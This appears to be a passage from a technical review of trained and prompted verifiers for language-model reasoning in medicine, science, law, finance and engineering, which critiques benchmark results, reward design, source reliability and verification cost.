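The correctness score is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The format score is 1 for well-formed output, 0.25 if the output is correct but has too many answer markers, and 0 otherwise. Training compares the rewards of several attempts at the same chain, as with the proof verifier of Shao and colleagues.

If all attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore keep only chains on which the attempts earn different rewards, and they draw new chains until they have 20,000. Suppose the verifier judges a chain correctly with probability p and every attempt is well formed. With eight attempts, the chain survives the filter with probability

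1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

This is 99% for p = 0.5 but only 34% for p = 0.95. As the verifier improves, the filter shifts training towards chains that are still difficult for it.

Med-TIV takes its labels from the Med-PRM training data but uses only the label for each whole chain, not the step labels. This makes training cheaper and avoids errors in the machine-generated step labels. But if the whole-chain label records only whether the answer matches the key, it has the same weakness as other outcome labels.

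The reward also doesn't depend on the quality of the searches. A verifier that searches for something irrelevant and then guesses the correct verdict gets the full reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may lead to poor or redundant searches.

### How much the search contributes

The table shows accuracy on MedQA with 32 chains per question. The last column is for a majority vote among only the chains that Med-TIV does not reject.

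| Generator | One chain | Majority vote | Best-of-32 | Vote among accepted chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 72.4% | 75.3% |
| AlphaMed-7B (medical) | 71.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.2% | 75.3% | 75.6% | 76.0% |

The paper's headline figures are relative gains over a single chain, 23.5% on MedQA and 32.0% on the harder MedXpertQA. In percentage points, the gains are 14.3 and 3.9, and accuracy on MedXpertQA is still only 16.0%. Compared with majority vote on MedQA, the verifier adds 8.9 points for the weakest generator but 0.7 for the strongest.

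All three generators end up between 75% and 76%. The verifier may mostly work out its own answer, as in the cisplatin example, and accept the chains that agree, in which case its knowledge would limit how high all three can score. Having the same trained model answer the questions directly would test this.

The 7-billion-parameter generator averaged 60.4% over four exams with Med-TIV and 56.7% with Med-PRM. Both verifiers had the same documents and retriever, but they also differ in training method and in whether they write a critique, so repeated searching may not explain the difference in scores.

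A separate experiment on MedQA compares trained verifiers with and without search:

| Generator | One chain | Verifier without search | Verifier with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 69.6% | 70.5% |
| AlphaMed-7B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 77.1% |

Search adds about one point in each row. Zhang, Wang and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with most of the improvement, but the increase from the first column to the second also includes the benefit of choosing among several chains. The table has no row for an untrained verifier, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training. The results also differ from those in the main table, which suggests a different setup.

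One point is a small difference for a method built around search. Exam questions mostly test established knowledge, which a language model may already have absorbed. Search might matter more for advice that depends on a new guideline or a local rule, but none of these exams tests that.

### Checking each step against a passage

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) checks every step before the generator writes the next one, on questions that require combining facts from several passages. Each step must state one fact that the passages support, written as two things and a relation between them, for example "2.5 mm² conductor – has resistance – 7.41 ohm per km".

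The verifier, an 8-billion-parameter model, either accepts the step or names the type of error, explains it and suggests a correction. A larger model created most of its flawed training examples by inserting errors into sound reasoning chains. Kwon and colleagues first removed the questions whose answers they couldn't trace through the passages, which made up 3% to 14% of each dataset. Adding such questions back to the training data lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

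In the main test, five generators with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered 3,000 questions, each with ten passages that included irrelevant ones.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No verification | 76.7% |
| Generator checks its own steps | 75.2% |
| SAFE | 85.6% |

The gain averaged 8.8 points. Self-checking made results slightly worse, so the gain came from the separate trained verifier. But the verifier did more than find errors, and may in effect have supplied parts of the solution. With the Gemma generator, accuracy was 77.8% without a verifier, 81.9% when the verifier only explained each error, and 85.5% when it only suggested corrections. With stronger generators, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, the gains were 3.0 and 3.3 points on 300 questions, or about ten questions each.

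Kwon and colleagues also removed one necessary passage and trained the verifier to detect the gap and write a search query. Accuracy rose from 44.9% without the passage to 85.8% with the search results. This is a promising way to handle missing evidence, but the comparison doesn't include a search that uses the original question as its query.

SAFE works well for facts that a document states outright. The 60 m in the cable example is harder to check, because that number may not appear in any passage. The verifier would have to combine a stated distance with a general rule about circuits.

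### Judging tool calls without running them

In scientific work, a step may be a database query or a program, and rerunning it can take minutes. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter process verifier to judge such steps without rerunning them. The verifier uses only the tool call and its output to judge whether the generator chose a suitable tool, entered the right values and interpreted the result correctly.

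The dataset has 17,818 chains and 86,314 labelled steps from biology, chemistry, physics and earth science. Language models wrote the chains using working tools. A step was labelled wrong if its program crashed or ran for more than five minutes, or if its search found nothing. The labels for the remaining steps depend on rollouts and a language model's assessment of the tool use.

The table gives F1 for step verdicts on held-out chains.

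| Model | Steps with tools | Steps without tools | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sci-PRM | 56.2% | 83.3% | 76.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (judge) | 55.9% | 78.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5-mini (judge) | 53.4% | 82.9% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (Sci-PRM's base model, as judge) | 49.6% | 76.9% | 68.2% |

Training improved the base model, but Sci-PRM is still much worse at judging steps that use tools than steps that don't. The paper is too generous in describing accuracy as high on both kinds of step. Results on steps that use tools range from 48.6% in chemistry to 84.6% in physics.

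In another test, the models had to tell real scientific papers from invented ones. Sci-PRM caught 88.2% of the invented papers but also rejected 46.2% of the real ones. GPT-5-mini caught a similar share of the invented papers, 87.0%, but rejected 82.2% of the real ones. An exact checker with access to a publication database should do much better than either, since it only has to check whether the title and identifier match.

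In a test on molecular biology, the base model judged tool steps with 51% accuracy from the text alone and 86% when it could run the code. (The paper's text gives 81% instead of 86%.) Running the code took 283 seconds on average, mostly spent waiting for outside services. Sci-PRM reached 76% accuracy in 0.76 seconds without running the code. That makes it a good choice for training, which needs thousands of verdicts, but running the code is better for a single important calculation when a five-minute wait is acceptable.

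When Sci-PRM chose among several reasoning chains, it beat majority vote by 1.5 to 2.1 points on three scientific benchmarks. It helped more as a training reward. On questions about molecules and proteins, a generator trained with it reached 54.6%, compared with 40.2% for one trained with an outcome verifier.

### Evidence in place of a score

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with a report of what the system checked and found. The system was not specially trained as a verifier, so it belongs with the prompted judges. In six separate roles, a language model extracts the claims, lists the conditions a correct result must meet, looks for gaps in that list, proposes a check for each condition, runs the checks and reviews the evidence. An ordinary program then computes the verdict by fixed rules. If a necessary check fails to run, the result cannot count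 as verified.

The model that lists the conditions for the final result is given the task but not the candidate's reasoning, so a flawed chain can't lead it to set easier requirements. For the cable question, the conditions might be that the chosen cable drops no more than 6.9 V and that every thinner option drops more. Chain B fails because its cable drops 7.1 V, while Chain C passes because 4 mm² meets both conditions. The report could still list Chain C's false conductor length as a refuted claim, but under the system's rules this doesn't change the verdict on the result.

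Sun, Chen and colleagues tested the system on five recorded attempts at each of 89 computer tasks. The attempts at 36 of these tasks included both successes and failures.

| Method | Tasks where it ranked a successful attempt first |
|---|---|
| Scores, same language model | 24 of 36 |
| Scores, best published setup | About 28 of 36 |
| Evidence reports | 30 of 36 |

The comparison favours the reports because a task counts if any successful attempt is among those tied for first place. A verifier that gave all five attempts the same verdict would get full marks. Numerical scores rarely tie, so they benefit little from this rule. The paper describes its tie-breaking in two incompatible ways, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

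The system also worked alongside an agent and reported failed checks while the agent could still act on them. The number of solved tasks rose from 8 to 11 of 12 on FrontierMath (difficult mathematics), from 63 to 73 of 87 on the computer tasks, and from 37 to 45 of 50 on a cybersecurity benchmark. The researchers ran each task once per condition.

In one case, an agent had written a fast program for a matrix calculation, and the benchmark gave it full marks. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix for which the program's answer violated the stated requirement. This is much stronger evidence than a low score because anyone can rerun that input. The report also shows the verifier's errors. In two of the six tasks it got wrong, the verifier took one clause of the task too literally and rejected the only successful attempt.

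### Law, finance and engineering

Most of the legal evidence concerns final decisions. In *LegalReasoner*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter process verifier on Hong Kong court cases. Each step's label is the lowest of three scores: whether the step fits the facts and the law, whether it advances the argument, and how often rollouts from it reach the court's decision. When the verifier flags a step, the system identifies the type of error and applies a matching correction, such as retrieving a statute or recalculating compensation with a program.

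Agreement with the courts on whether to support the plaintiff was 80.3%, compared with 72.4% for a fine-tuned model of the same size. On Chinese criminal cases, it rose from 68.2% to 77.0%. These gains reflect the combined effect of the verifier, the corrections and a step that splits each case into disputed points. The main test also has only two possible answers, so unsound reasoning can easily lead to the same answer as the court's. Shi and colleagues also compared the details of the rulings, where coverage rose from 54.6% to 64.6%, but this doesn't measure how many flawed steps the verifier catches.

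Other legal work covers parts of the problem. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models pick the better of two legal responses, with law students checking the preference labels. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) rewards a generator for the share of its cited statutes that match real provisions, so three real citations out of four give a reward of 0.75. A real statute may still not apply to the case, so *LawThinker* (2026) has a module that checks every retrieved source for accuracy, relevance to the facts and compliance with legal procedure.

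In finance, *Fin-PRM* (2025) trains one verifier on labels for individual steps and whole reasoning chains. A step counts as correct only if it is valid and useful, so the label again mixes correctness with progress. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) uses a checker that tests the arithmetic and the sources of cited figures without access to the correct answer.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide suitable test material for finance in *FinReasoning*. They inserted one to three errors into each of 1,800 long financial texts, using types of error they had seen in real model output, and recorded each error's location and correction. Of the 19 general and financial language models they tested, the financial ones were poor at this kind of auditing. There is little evidence so far that anyone has tested a trained finance verifier on such errors.

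There is even less evidence for engineering. Lee and colleagues and *VersaPRM* report engineering results only for answer selection. Among the tests of step verdicts, Sci-PRM's physics calculations are the closest to engineering, but physics problems seldom require the building codes and product data that a wiring plan depends on.

### Wrong, outdated and unsuitable sources

A verifier that relies on outside sources can repeat their mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Med-TIV's collection may lack recent findings, rare diseases and regional guidelines. If a guideline has changed, the verifier may reject correct new advice and cite a reputable but outdated textbook as evidence.

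A figure from a correct source can be wrong for the conditions in which it is used. The resistances in the cable example apply to copper at 20 °C, but a loaded cable can reach 70 °C, where copper's resistance is about 20% higher. On a 40 m run, the 4 mm² cable drops 5.9 V with the table's figure but 7.1 V at 70 °C, which is over the limit. A lookup would confirm the figure in the advice and a recalculation would confirm the arithmetic, but neither would show that the cable is too thin.

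A verifier therefore has to judge whether a source applies, as well as find it. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians on criteria for asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the decision. They used the criteria to train generators, not verifiers. A 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 26 to 49 out of 100 for appraising evidence and from 9 to 19 for reviewing the decision. Both scores remained low, although accuracy on medical questions was 4.7 points higher than when training rewarded only the answer.

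### Several acceptable routes to one recommendation

Advice can also be sound without following the source that the verifier finds. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026) gives the example of a blood test for patients with chest pain. A British and a Brazilian guideline go through different steps but support the same recommendation. A verifier that checks reasoning against only one of them would wrongly flag reasoning that follows the other.

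Bhatt and Zitnik trained a 14-billion-parameter generator on cancer guidelines in several ways.

| Training | Weighted accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Examples with answers and one reference route | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER, with several candidate routes | 82.5 | 73.5 |

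Adding a single reference route made the model follow the guideline more closely but cost 14 points of accuracy. GUIDER, their own method, generates four candidate routes per case and rewards the generator for resembling them, but only if its answer is right:

reward = answer × (1 + 0.2 × similarity to the routes)

where "answer" is 1 or 0. GUIDER trains the routes and the answers together, so the table doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from allowing several routes. It also weights each candidate by how much of the reference route it covers, and measures similarity by shared words. A valid route with different steps and vocabulary may still earn little.

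A verifier that checks reasoning against a guideline may reject valid steps, depending on how it uses the guideline. In the medical bias assessments of Pronesti and colleagues, fixed rules define the decision path, so a program can reject any departure from it. For most advice, a safer test is whether each step has support in some applicable source. For example, a verifier should accept the work of an electrician who calculates the voltage drop and of one who reads the longest permitted run from a manufacturer's table.

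### The cost of checking

Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that Med-TIV needs an eighth as many chains as earlier medical verifiers. On MedQA, it reached 72.1% with 4 chains, whereas Med-PRM needed 32 to reach 70.0%. This comparison leaves out the compute used for verification. Even if Med-PRM's scoring took no compute, Med-TIV would use less in total as long as checking a chain, including searches, takes less compute than writing seven chains.

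The evidence reports take more time. The system of Sun, Chen and colleagues, working alongside an agent, took about ten times as long as the agent alone. An agent given ten times as long without a verifier might also have solved more tasks, but the researchers leave that comparison to future work.

They suggest running more checks where most needed and reusing checks across candidates. Reuse would help whenever several chains use the same fact. If all 32 chains for the cable question rely on 7.41 ohm per kilometre, the verifier needs to look that figure up only once.
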